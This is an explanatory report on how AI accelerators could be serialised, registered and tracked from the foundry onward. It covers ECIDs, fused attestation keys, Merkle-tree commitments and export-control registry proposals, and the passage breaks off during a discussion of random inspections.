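# Tracking AI accelerators from the foundry: chip serial numbers and the problem of foundries that do not take part

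## How an AI accelerator is made and what its serial numbers identify

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running artificial intelligence models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. In China, Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend. Companies that train the largest models connect tens of thousands of accelerators. Because accelerators are physical objects, a government can count or withhold them far more easily than data or software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating computing power on this difference, and adds that very few companies can make the chips.

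Tracking accelerators from the foundry is one way to use that advantage. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Under the various proposals, every accelerator would receive a number at manufacture, a registry would list the numbers, and later holders would report to the registry. But if a foundry did not report its output, its chips would be missing from the registry, and foundries are in several countries, some of which have reason not to take part.

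Tracking could help enforce export controls, which require sellers to get their government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to chips made abroad with US technology. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the restrictions are meant to degrade Chinese AI capabilities in the short term and give the United States time to extend its lead.

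Tracking could also help to verify an international agreement on AI, in which states might promise to limit or declare their largest training runs. No such agreement exists, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places the proposals at a conceptual or early negotiating stage. Verification would require a more complete registry than export control does. While an export-control agency mostly wants to know where goods under its own jurisdiction went, a treaty inspector would need a total for every party, including chips that no American company designed, made or sold.

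### From the design to the data centre

This section uses Nvidia's GB300 generation as an example. The work begins in California, where Nvidia's engineers design the circuit. Nvidia has no wafer plant of its own, so it orders its chips from a foundry. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90 per cent in 2024.

The finished layout goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC reports that it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025 and sold none of them under its own name. Its plants make accelerators alongside phone processors and car chips. The foundry's customer is the accelerator's designer, which is rarely the company that will run it.

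Fabrication starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and at some steps wafers wait in batches of 25. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Nvidia's dies are close to the largest a lithography machine can print, roughly 800 square millimetres, so only about sixty fit on a wafer.

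In the next step, wafer test, fine probes touch the contacts of each die, and the tester records which dies work, which work in part and which fail. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Failed dies are supposed to be scrapped, so a count of wafers does not give a count of products.

Packaging turns bare dies into parts that can be mounted on a circuit board. A GB300-generation GPU has two large dies side by side, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around them. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the dies and memory using its CoWoS process. Tom's Hardware lists 11 TSMC plants for advanced packaging, all in Taiwan. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) package many other chips, and the largest are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States.

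Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then solder the packages to boards and build the boards into servers. A single rack of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs, and therefore 144 of the large dies. The buyers are mainly cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out much of the computing in their data centres to customers.

*NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026), a hardware news item relaying Taiwan's Commercial Times, reports that TSMC had made some of its first GB300 dies at its Arizona plant by July 2026. Those dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Two Taiwanese manufacturers, Foxconn and Wistron, have server lines in Houston and Dallas, so an accelerator could start in Phoenix and end up in Texas after crossing the Pacific twice. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, noted that TSMC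 was still seeking a permit for its first Arizona packaging plant when TSMC presented its results for the last quarter of 2025. Until such a plant opens, dies made in the United States are packaged abroad.

### What the numbers identify

Every company on this route numbers things, mostly in order to trace defects and handle returns. The numbers differ in what they single out.

| Identifier | Who assigns it | What it singles out | Where it sits |
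|---|---|---|---|
| Lot number | Foundry | A batch of wafers, commonly 25 | The foundry's production records |
| Wafer number | Foundry or wafer supplier | One wafer | Laser marks near the wafer's edge |
| Die position | Foundry or test company | One die, by row and column | The map of test results |
| Package marking | Packaging company | A product type and production batch; on some products, one unit | The surface of the package |
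| Board serial | Board manufacturer or designer | One circuit board | A label, and often a memory chip on the board |
| Server serial | Server manufacturer | One machine | A label on the chassis, and the machine's firmware |

The lot number, wafer number and position on the wafer together identify any die that a given foundry has made. But the wafer number is on the wafer's edge, which the saw removes, and after dicing, sixty dies from one wafer look the same. They can be told apart only if the factory has written each die's identity into the silicon, as an electronic chip identifier (ECID), or if every later machine records without error which die it picked up.

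Another company, often in another country, assigns the board serial number much later. That number identifies the board. To trace the board to a die, an investigator needs three records: one that pairs the board with a package, one that pairs the package with its dies, and the foundry's record of the wafer. Different companies may hold these records, and none of them has a commercial reason to publish them.

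Even a correct pairing of board serial and chip can go out of date. When a repair shop replaces a faulty package, the board keeps its old serial but carries a different chip. Someone who wants to hide a chip's origin can swap packages on purpose or, more easily, change the label and rewrite the memory chip. A die that leaves the supply chain before board assembly has no board serial, so a registry of boards or servers would not record it, even if every board maker were honest.

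It is not fully settled whether every accelerator could carry a tamper-resistant number. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still called it an open question how to add a physical identifier cheaply and without harming the chip. Nvidia had by then made some progress with its earlier H100 accelerator. According to Ansari, the company fuses cryptographic keys into the GPU at manufacture. Such a key is much harder to move to another chip than a label is.

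### Which foundries can make advanced accelerators

The industry names each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres (nm). The number no longer matches any dimension on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. Current Nvidia accelerators need a process in the 4 nm class or better.

TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips, and nearly all of its 2 nm chips come from Taiwan, according to CNBC figures cited in UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. TrendForce's estimates for the second quarter of 2026, reproduced in the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, put TSMC at 72.5 per cent of all foundry revenue, Samsung at 5.9 and China's SMIC at 5.4. That revenue includes cheap older chips, so the shares understate TSMC's dominance in accelerators and are a poor guide to how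 many accelerators SMIC can make.

Arizona is TSMC's only site outside Taiwan that produces at this level. The first plant there is in mass production, and the second should follow in the third quarter of 2027 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026). Samsung has advanced lines in South Korea and is preparing another at Taylor, Texas, which should start up at the end of 2026 and reach volume production in 2027 (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*). One of the products planned for Taylor is Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems (Nam, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, 2026), which is evidence of what the plant could make for data centres.

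| Plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Tainan, Taiwan | 5 and 3 nm | In production | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC Fab 20, Hsinchu, and Fab 22, Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | Output rising | Tom's Hardware |
| TSMC Fab 21, first plant, Phoenix, Arizona | 4 nm | In production | TSMC; The Korea Times |
| TSMC Fab 21, second plant, Phoenix, Arizona | 3 nm | Production due in the third quarter of 2027 | Tom's Hardware; The Korea Times |
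| Samsung, first plant, Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Start-up due at the end of the year | 서 |

Intel also has the technology, chiefly at its Fab 52 in Arizona, but makes almost everything for itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's foundry division took in $17.8 billion in 2025, of which $307 million came from outside customers, mainly for packaging. SMIC, which has no EUV machines, makes Ascend processors for Huawei.

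A registry that covered TSMC, Samsung and Intel would thus take in nearly all advanced production outside China, and would involve only three companies and three home governments (Taiwan, South Korea and the United States). The list would grow if the registry also covered less advanced chips. US rules on foundries apply to logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, a threshold that would include TSMC's plant in Nanjing, on the Chinese mainland, with about 20,000 wafers a month at 16/12 nm according to TrendForce. Ansari cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide below 14 nm.

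### Serialisation, registry, custody and location

Discussions of chip tracking often run four things together. A government can have any one of them without the rest.

Serialisation gives each die or finished accelerator its own number, so that two people can establish, even years apart, that they have looked at the same object. It does not by itself control where chips go, since a smuggled chip can carry a valid number.

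A chip registry records which accelerators exist, who holds each one and where. Its accuracy depends on the people who report to it, so an auditor needs an independent check. The natural check is mass balance, which means that the number of chips made should equal the total registered, held in stock and destroyed. Only production records can supply the number made, and the quantities that matter are small by factory standards. A lot of 25 wafers with sixty dies on each yields 1,500 dies, enough for 750 two-die accelerators before losses. Fourteen such lots missing from the records would be enough for a cluster of 10,000 accelerators if every die worked. Realistic losses would raise the number of lots needed, but it would still be a tiny fraction of the output of a plant that starts tens of thousands of wafers a month.

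Chain of custody is the unbroken record of every holder of a chip from manufacture to destruction. In a well-run system, it and the registry would be a single mechanism, as Ansari treats them, but one can exist without the other. A census of data centres would produce a registry with no record of past holders. A careful history may stop at a reseller who no longer responds to enquiries, so that nobody knows who holds the chip now. Because this can happen at every sale, chain of custody requires cooperation from far more companies than serialisation does.

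Location verification is a technical check that a chip is where its holder says it is. In the method Ansari describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The check can expose a false address without any help from resellers. However, the chip must be able to reply with a key that the server recognises, so somebody must have enrolled it beforehand. An accelerator from a foundry outside the registry would never receive the challenge.

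## The identity number burned into each die, and the foundry's record of it

Chip companies introduced the electronic chip identifier (ECID), the number the factory writes into each die, for their own purposes. A registry would be a new use for it.

### Writing and reading the number

An ECID is usually stored in a row of electronic fuses. Each fuse is a tiny link in the circuit that stores one bit, for instance 0 while the link is intact and 1 once it is broken. The test equipment writes a 1 by sending a pulse of current that breaks the link, and no later signal can restore it.

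The equipment burns in the identity number during wafer test, while every die still has a known place in the grid. The probes move from die to die in a fixed order, so the test computer has each die's row and column as well as the lot and wafer numbers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability* quotes an engineer at the equipment maker Onto Innovation, who lists the usual contents as the lot, the wafer number, the position on the wafer and the test program. A patent application, *Visual Identification Of Semiconductor Dies*, describes the practice as already known. In one microcontroller (a small processor for appliances and machines) from the American manufacturer Microchip, the serial number consists of the lot number, the wafer number and the coordinates, according to the company's *Signature Row*. The processor can read the number but cannot write or erase it.

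In an invented lot, N4K72C, the die at column 5, row 3 of wafer 17 might have the ECID N4K72C-17-05-03. The lot's six letters or digits need 32 bits, a wafer number up to 25 needs five, and the column and row need four each on a wafer with sixty dies. The ECID therefore takes 45 fuses, one per bit. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

Engineers also have a common method for reading the number. The engineering association IEEE (2013) added it to its 1990 standard 1149.1, which most engineers call JTAG. The standard defines a test port of four or five pins through which a technician can examine a chip on a finished circuit board. An instruction called ECIDCODE makes the chip send its ECID through this port bit by bit. IEEE's standards are voluntary, and this instruction is optional even for chips that comply. A compliant chip may therefore have no ECID, or have one that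 only the manufacturer's own software can read.

C. J. Clark, who chaired the working group, told IEEE-USA InSight that the tools for reading an ECID cost less than $250. He compared the ECID to the serial number on a banknote, since a buyer could check a shipment against a list of stolen chips. He also expected most digital chips to carry such a number within five years of the standard starting to be adopted. Clark ran a company that sells test technology, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast, but Semiconductor Engineering now describes ECIDs as typical of digital chips. Designers can also buy the circuit ready-made, such as one that Clark's company developed with the memory designer Sidense (Law, 2017).

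An inspector with physical access to a board can use the test port without opening the chip's package, provided the board maker has left the pins within reach and the designer has not locked the port. Designers sometimes lock it on finished products because attackers can use it too.

### Who has the list

Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that TSMC already has a "golden record" of every accelerator die it has made, meaning an authoritative list against which anyone could compare a chip found later. Such a list would be convenient for a registry. Cankaya infers that it exists because the IEEE standard is more than ten years old and a foundry needs chip identities to trace defects. He would be surprised if TSMC did not have these identities, but he cites no document from TSMC.

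The inference is plausible for lots and wafers, which a foundry must track to run its plant, but weaker for single dies. Cankaya says the ECID is written while the die is still at the fab, but a separate test company may carry out the wafer test, and the designer normally has a say in the test program. The test company or Nvidia could therefore hold the file of numbers actually written. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a study of how trustworthy chips are made, estimates that packaging and testing may give as many as ten parties access to a chip. A government that wanted the golden record would first have to find out which of them wrote the numbers and how long each keeps its files.

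### Why a registry also needs a secret

Anyone who has read a chip's ECID can report it later without having the chip. If a registry asked a data centre to report its ECIDs over the internet, the operator could send numbers copied from chips that had long since gone elsewhere, and the list would still look correct.

A secret key inside the chip prevents this. The chip signs messages with this private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. To test a chip, a verifier sends it a random number that nobody has used before, and the chip signs the number and returns it. A recording of an earlier reply would fail the test because it would contain a different number. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which describes the results that its verification service returns, includes a field for this number.

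The keys that Nvidia fuses into the H100 work this way, although their purpose is not tracking. Cloud customers wanted assurance that a data centre's operator could not read their data, which required proof, called attestation, that they were using a genuine GPU running genuine firmware. Nvidia publishes little about the mechanism. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed it by intercepting the exchanges between Nvidia's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents. They conclude that each GPU has a unique Device Identity Key, fused in when the silicon was manufactured, and that only one small security processor on the chip can read it.

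A public key is of little use unless someone vouches that it belongs to a real GPU. Nvidia does this with certificates, which are signed statements about keys. An earlier version of the same paper, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), describes a chain of five. The first is Nvidia's root certificate, followed by one for the GPU model and one for the provisioner, the authority that issues identities to devices. The provisioner signs the certificate of the individual GPU. The GPU then uses its own identity key to sign a certificate for a working key, which it derives from the fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks every signature and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

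Later Nvidia generations have kept this arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation on Blackwell, the generation after the H100, which also leads back to the manufacturer. Other designers can do the same. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) presents a security unit that gives each accelerator from the British company Graphcore its own cryptographic identity, with certificates that Graphcore would issue.

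A registry could store the public key next to the ECID. A correct reply would then show that the registered chip, or at least something that holds its private key, was running a moment ago. It would not show who owned the chip, and finding out where it was would also require location verification.

### Who writes the keys

The published accounts agree that the key is written into the chip during manufacturing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* places this step at silicon manufacture. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page from the German security company Edgeless Systems, places it at production time and adds that Nvidia's certificate authority certifies the matching public key. It is therefore fairly clear that Nvidia vouches for the keys, but the accounts don't establish whether TSMC, a test company or Nvidia's own staff operate the machine that writes them.

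Documents on related products suggest how this might work for accelerators. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the ConnectX-9 network chip receives its device certificate in write-protected memory during manufacturing. For the switch trays that connect GPUs in a rack, Nvidia describes provisioning authorities at the manufacturing facilities, which certify the devices under a higher authority at headquarters. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, written for an openly published security design, similarly recommends that the chip derive its identity from a secret seed in its fuses and that an outside authority endorse that identity over an isolated network in the factory. If accelerators follow this pattern, the designer decides which chips receive a certificate, even though the work happens at the foundry or test company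 and on its equipment.

A registry could check the record of ECIDs, which would come from whoever tested the wafers, against the record of certified keys, which would come from Nvidia. But everyone who relies on the keys also relies on Nvidia. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists trust in the vendor's key hierarchy as a condition of the fused identity. If a government forced it to, Nvidia could certify software that imitates a GPU. An American export-control office might accept that risk, but a Chinese treaty inspector probably would not. The ConnectX-9 has free slots in which customers can install their own certificate chains, and similar slots on accelerators would let a registry add a certificate that did not depend on Nvidia alone.

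### Identity from the irregularities of the silicon

According to Semiconductor Engineering, attackers can compromise keys stored in fuses, and the memories used for ECIDs are becoming less reliable as transistors shrink. Many designers therefore use physical unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits that derive an identity from tiny accidental differences between chips.

The most common kind uses static memory, which nearly every digital chip contains. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program has written to it. The value depends on minute differences between the cell's transistors, and most cells settle at the same value every time. A block of 256 or 1,024 bytes gives a pattern that no other chip shares. A few cells are so evenly balanced that their values change from one start to the next, so an error-correcting circuit corrects these changes before the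 chip turns the pattern into a key. The chip does not have to store the key while the power is off.

The claims that PUFs are impossible to clone come largely from the companies that sell them. Even if the claims are right, a PUF contains no lot or wafer number, because nobody chose its value. Somebody has to power up the chip at the factory, obtain the resulting public key and enter it in the registry with the die's origin. Without this enrolment, a later reading could show that two inspections examined the same chip, but not where it came from.

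*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes a more experimental method, which recognises a GPU by small peculiarities in the timing of its memory and needs no special hardware or vendor key. It could in principle help with accelerators whose designer refuses to cooperate, but someone would still need to have measured each chip before losing track of it.

### What tampering can achieve

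The easiest attacks don't alter the die. Someone can change the labels and board serial numbers, or modify a server's software so that it reports a false ECID. An inspector who reads the ECID directly from the die through the test port will detect both.

An attacker gains little by blowing more fuses electrically, because a pulse can change a 0 to a 1 but not a 1 back to a 0. The stored number 0101 could become 0111 or 1111, but never 0011. Cankaya concludes that an attacker could spoil an ECID this way but not replace it with one of his choice. A designer can also add check bits that record how many fuses are intact, so that breaking any more produces a mismatch. A spoiled number may still help a smuggler who only wants to hide where a chip came from, because the chip might keep working, and an inspector would know that someone had tampered with it but not which registry entry to look up.

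To write a different number, an attacker would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Gu and colleagues leave attacks that require opening the package out of their analysis because the dense layers of a modern GPU make them difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Anyone altering 10,000 accelerators would take this risk with each one, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars. Cankaya expects that a laboratory could also detect resealed packages, perhaps from traces of acid, but says he found no published demonstration of the acid test on tampered chips.

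Extracting a private key would be more useful, because an ordinary computer could then answer challenges in the name of an accelerator that was somewhere else or switched off. Revoking the certificate would end the deception, but somebody would have to notice it first. Each stolen key works for only one chip, so hiding a large cluster would take thousands of extractions or a theft from wherever the factory handles the keys.

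Ansari distinguishes between companies, well-resourced non-state groups and states as adversaries, and argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that an inspector can find signs of interference. He draws on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies what states do with nuclear material. This seems the right standard for identity numbers. A state laboratory could probably falsify the numbers on a few chips, but it would have difficulty doing so for a data centre's worth without leaving a damaged or resealed package somewhere in the inspector's sample.

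### One accelerator, several dies

The two large dies in a GB300-generation GPU may come from different wafers or lots. The registry therefore has to record which dies were packaged together, and the package and board numbers under which an inspector will find them.

| Stage | Identifiers that the record connects | Company that would make the record |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer test | Position on the wafer and ECID | Foundry or test company |
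| Mounting of the dies | ECIDs of both dies and the code on the substrate | Packaging company |
| Closing of the package | Substrate code and package barcode | Packaging company |
| Final test | ECIDs, read again, and package barcode | Test company |
| Board assembly | Package barcode and board serial | Contract manufacturer |

The packaging company mounts the dies on a small carrier called the substrate. A manager at Amkor told Semiconductor Engineering that in his industry, each substrate has a square code of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 dots, which a camera scans at every station. The last step, he said, is to add a barcode to the package and link the barcode to the substrate.

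Between the saw and the carrier, a machine picks each loose die from a known place on a tape and sets it down in another known place. Onto Innovation notes that until a part has a physical mark, tracing its origin depends on accurate records. The ECID allows those records to be checked, because it can be read again when the finished package is powered up for the final test. If it differs from the packaging company's records, somebody has mixed up or exchanged a die.

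Reading both numbers is harder than reading one because the pins on the board may connect directly to only one die. Crouch (2016) described this problem to the International Test Conference, along with a solution then in preparation, in which a main test port passes instructions to secondary ports for the other dies. An accelerator registry would have to require that every large die remain readable after packaging.

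The packaging company should also record losses. If one of the two dies is found to be faulty after mounting, the package may be scrap even though the other die works, and the company should then report both ECIDs as destroyed. Otherwise an employee could write off good packages as failures and sell them, and the foundry's list would contain dies that appeared in no other record.

Linking all these records would require agreement between the companies that hold them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on chip traceability in January 2026. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that participants considered the task too large for any single company, but few wanted to give up their own systems for a universal one. They were willing to agree on standards but reluctant to reveal proprietary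 data, and they did not agree on who should pay. The listed speakers and panellists included people from AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft, but none from Nvidia or TSMC. NIST planned to begin work on a prototype within months and to hold another workshop on it in spring 2027.

### Signed handovers

The companies could keep their own systems and still leave a trail that outsiders could check. Cankaya, Zhang and Guin (2019) demonstrated a scheme in which every company in the supply chain signs the ECID together with a record of its handover. For example, the foundry might sign a statement that it passed die N4K72C-17-05-03 to a packaging company, which would sign in turn when it passed the finished package to a board maker, and so on until the accelerator reached a data centre. *Silicon Provenance*, an account of a talk published by SEMI, the industry's main association, describes a similar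 aim, which is for every major step from fabrication to distribution to leave a secure and unalterable record.

Signatures make it hard to fake a chip's history, since a forger would need the private keys of all the companies involved. They also make it hard for a company to deny a handover it has signed. But a signature only shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. Two dishonest traders can sign for a delivery that never took place. The signed record also ends at the first holder who stops signing, and a die that the factory never signed for has no such record.

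### Publishing a fingerprint of the record

Tracking starts with the foundry's own list of chips, which is only as reliable as the people who can edit it. Cankaya worries about insiders. He recounts that in August 2025 the Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets of the 2 nm process. They had allegedly taken more than 1,000 photographs of company screens. The Decoder's *US considers tracking AI chips, TSMC fires employees* reports that TSMC dismissed staff over the theft. The case shows that TSMC has disloyal insiders, but not that its records are at risk, since an employee who can photograph a screen cannot necessarily alter a production database. Still, an insider bribed by smugglers would have good reason to delete the records of the chips the smugglers had diverted.

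Cankaya proposes that TSMC keep the record secret but publish a fingerprint of the whole record, made with a hash function. A hash function turns any data into a short string, commonly 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same string, while a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can work out the data from the string except by guessing.

Suppose the record contains only four chips, A, B, C and D. TSMC hashes each entry to get four strings, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together to get *ab*, and *c* and *d* together to get *cd*. Finally, it hashes *ab* and *cd* together to get the root, which is the only string it publishes. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

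Two years later, an inspector finds chip C in a warehouse and asks whether it was in the record. TSMC discloses the entry for C and the two strings *d* and *ab*. The inspector hashes the entry to get *c*, combines it with *d* to get *cd*, and then combines *ab* with *cd*. If the result matches the published root, C was in the record when TSMC published the root. If someone has since changed the entry for C, or deleted it and rebuilt the tree, the result will not match.

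The proof for one chip among four needs two hashes from the tree. Each doubling of the record adds one more, because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes. Doubling a one-chip record 22 times gives 4,194,304 chips, so a proof for one chip among four million takes about 22 hashes, or roughly 700 bytes.

The scheme described so far leaks information about other chips. The inspector who checks chip C also receives *d*, the hash of the entry for D, and ECIDs follow a pattern that an outsider can guess. Six letters or digits allow about 2.2 billion lot numbers, so with 1,500 dies to a lot, the format used above allows about 3.3 trillion ECIDs. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try all of them in under an hour and find the one that produces *d*. With enough proofs, a competitor could begin to reconstruct TSMC's production.

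To prevent this, TSMC would add a salt, a long random number different for every chip, to each entry before hashing it. TSMC would keep each salt secret until it had to prove that entry. A 128-bit salt has more than 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so guessing the ECID no longer helps. TSMC would also have to preserve the salts, since it cannot prove an entry whose salt it has lost.

Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a new root whenever it adds a new batch, without disclosing the batch's size. Additions and falsifications both change the root, so an outsider cannot distinguish the two by comparing the old root with the new one. Certificate Transparency, the public log of website certificates that Cankaya takes as his model, solves this with a further proof that the new tree contains the old one unaltered. TSMC could give such proofs to an auditor, or simply make a separate tree for each batch.

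Cankaya says the cost is practically nothing, which is true of the calculation. TSMC's lawyers might see a legal risk, because prosecutors could demand a record that the company can no longer revise. But Cankaya has a good argument for acting early, since a root published before any dispute over particular chips is more credible than one published when TSMC is already under pressure from one side.

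The more serious limitation is that the commitment cannot show whether TSMC entered every chip it made. If the plant also made a fifth chip, E, and somebody left it out, the root would still be valid and the proofs for A, B, C and D would still work. An inspector who found E would have useful evidence of the omission, because TSMC could not produce a proof for E or add it to the old record. Until then, nothing in the commitment would indicate that E exists. Certificate Transparency suffers less from omissions because browsers can reject a certificate that is not in the log, whereas an accelerator runs whether or not anyone has entered it.

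In a footnote, Cankaya calls this scenario somewhat contrived, because somebody would have had to make secret chips before governments much wanted them and pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is persuasive for the accelerators TSMC made in the past, when nobody expected a registry, but much less so for future production, since announcing a registry would create a reason to keep chips out of it. The argument does not apply to a foundry that never publishes a root. To discover that E is missing, an auditor needs a figure from outside the record, such as the number of wafers that entered the plant.

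## A registry that starts at the factory

A foundry's list can show which chips exist, but not where they went. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed registries that would show both, mostly to enforce American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. All would give each accelerator an entry with its serial number and current owner. The proposals differ on when the entry is created, and a chip that leaves the supply chain before then would never get one.

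### Where the record begins

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes tracking chips from the foundry onward. The aim is to let governments check compliance with rules on large training runs, which requires knowing how many accelerators exist and who owns them. Monitors would watch the production lines of advanced foundries, for instance through continuous video of key machines, and follow the wafers to the companies that cut and package them. If wafers or dies went missing on the way, whoever held them last would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its owner, its serial number would go into a directory of chip owners, and the owner would have to report any later sale or damage.

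*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) is a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its proposal has a narrower aim and would start tracking chips later, at export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports within the US Commerce Department, would keep a registry of exported accelerators. Exporters would report the chips as a condition of a licence that BIS would normally grant, much as exporters of certain high-performance computers already report their shipments. Later owners would report resale, loss and destruction.

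Fist and Grunewald chose the point of sale because a few companies make most of the sales. That keeps the registry cheap, but it leaves gaps. A registry of exports does not record an accelerator that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia, so a smuggler could buy chips inside the United States and take them abroad without falsifying any entry. It also does not record a die that goes missing before sale.

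In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), the research organisation Convergence Analysis examined a broader American registry, in which US vendors would register accelerators at manufacture and holders would report each transfer. It cited American arms-export rules as a precedent. It expected the government to leave out security features inside the chip, which it considered difficult to implement and probably possible to bypass. The keys that Nvidia fuses into its GPUs suggest that such features are easier to implement than the organisation thought.

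| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | From when | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Foundries under observation, packaging companies, then owners | Wafers and dies, then each chip's number and owner | Production | A consortium of governments |
| CNAS | Exporters, then owners | Each exported chip's number and owner, then resale, loss or destruction | Export sale | BIS |
| Sastry and colleagues | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | Transfers | Production | An international registry |
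| Convergence Analysis | US vendors, then holders | Manufacture and transfers | Manufacture | BIS |

Several American measures and proposals from 2025 and 2026 address parts of this problem. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) recommends, among other things, that exporters notify BIS when they send advanced AI chips abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025).

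In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200, a relative of the H100, to Chinese buyers. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, that shipments to China may not exceed 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to American users, and that the exporter must document who will use the chips. Exporters certify the sales figures themselves, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). BIS can't check those figures against individual chips unless it also has the chips' serial numbers.

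The same rule requires the H200s to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States before they go to China. Tang and Tran explain this as a way to collect a 25 per cent tariff. The laboratory would also be a convenient place to read every chip's ECID, although Tang and Tran mention no requirement to do so.

Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft rule that would require companies to get American approval for almost any export of accelerators. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai discusses the draft's withdrawal. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

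### One chip from wafer test to scrap

For example, the invented die from lot N4K72C passes wafer test, and the foundry reports it as a working die of a type that the designer has declared an accelerator. The packaging company then records it and a second die as package P1, and the contract manufacturer records that P1 is on board B1. A cloud company in Malaysia buys the finished server. The CNAS registry would receive its first entry for the chip only at this point, after at least three companies had handled it.

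Two years later the cloud company sells the server to a smaller firm. The registry should wait for the buyer to confirm the sale, because an owner who had really sent the server to China could name an innocent buyer. Preferably, the chip should also sign a fresh challenge at the buyer's premises. If neither side reports the sale, P1 stays in the cloud company's name. Sellers have a good reason to report, because otherwise the cloud company has to explain where P1 is when an inspector asks to see it.

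Then P1 fails, and a repair shop replaces it with package P2. The board keeps its serial number, so the registry needs two reports, one that P2 is now on B1 and one that the repair shop has P1.

Such repairs would be the most common event the registry records. CNAS estimated that about 5 per cent of data-centre accelerators fail each year. It multiplied the failure rate that Nvidia specifies for its A100 by five, because an older GPU in the Titan supercomputer had failed about five times as often as its specification implied. CNAS argues that, with so many chips already being replaced, removing a few more for inspection would hardly disturb a data centre. But the same failure rate would let the owner of 100,000 accelerators report 5,000 failures a year without attracting attention, even if some of the chips still worked.

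Someone other than P1's owner should therefore make its last entry, such as an approved recycler who reads the number and crushes the chip. A completely dead chip cannot send its ECID, so the recycler may have to rely on the package's barcode, which a thief could have copied onto another broken part. Shavit would have officials investigate when one owner loses or destroys many chips. That rule would probably miss an owner who regularly reports a few false failures. Comparing failure rates among owners with similar equipment would be more likely to expose them.

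### How many chips an inspector must see

BIS could not visit every accelerator, so CNAS proposed random inspections. Suppose that the registry lists a million accelerators and that smugglers have taken 10,000 of them to China. An inspector who picks one entry at random has a 99 per cent chance of choosing a chip that is where it should be. After *n* picks, the chance of having found nothing wrong is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. It falls to 10 per cent at

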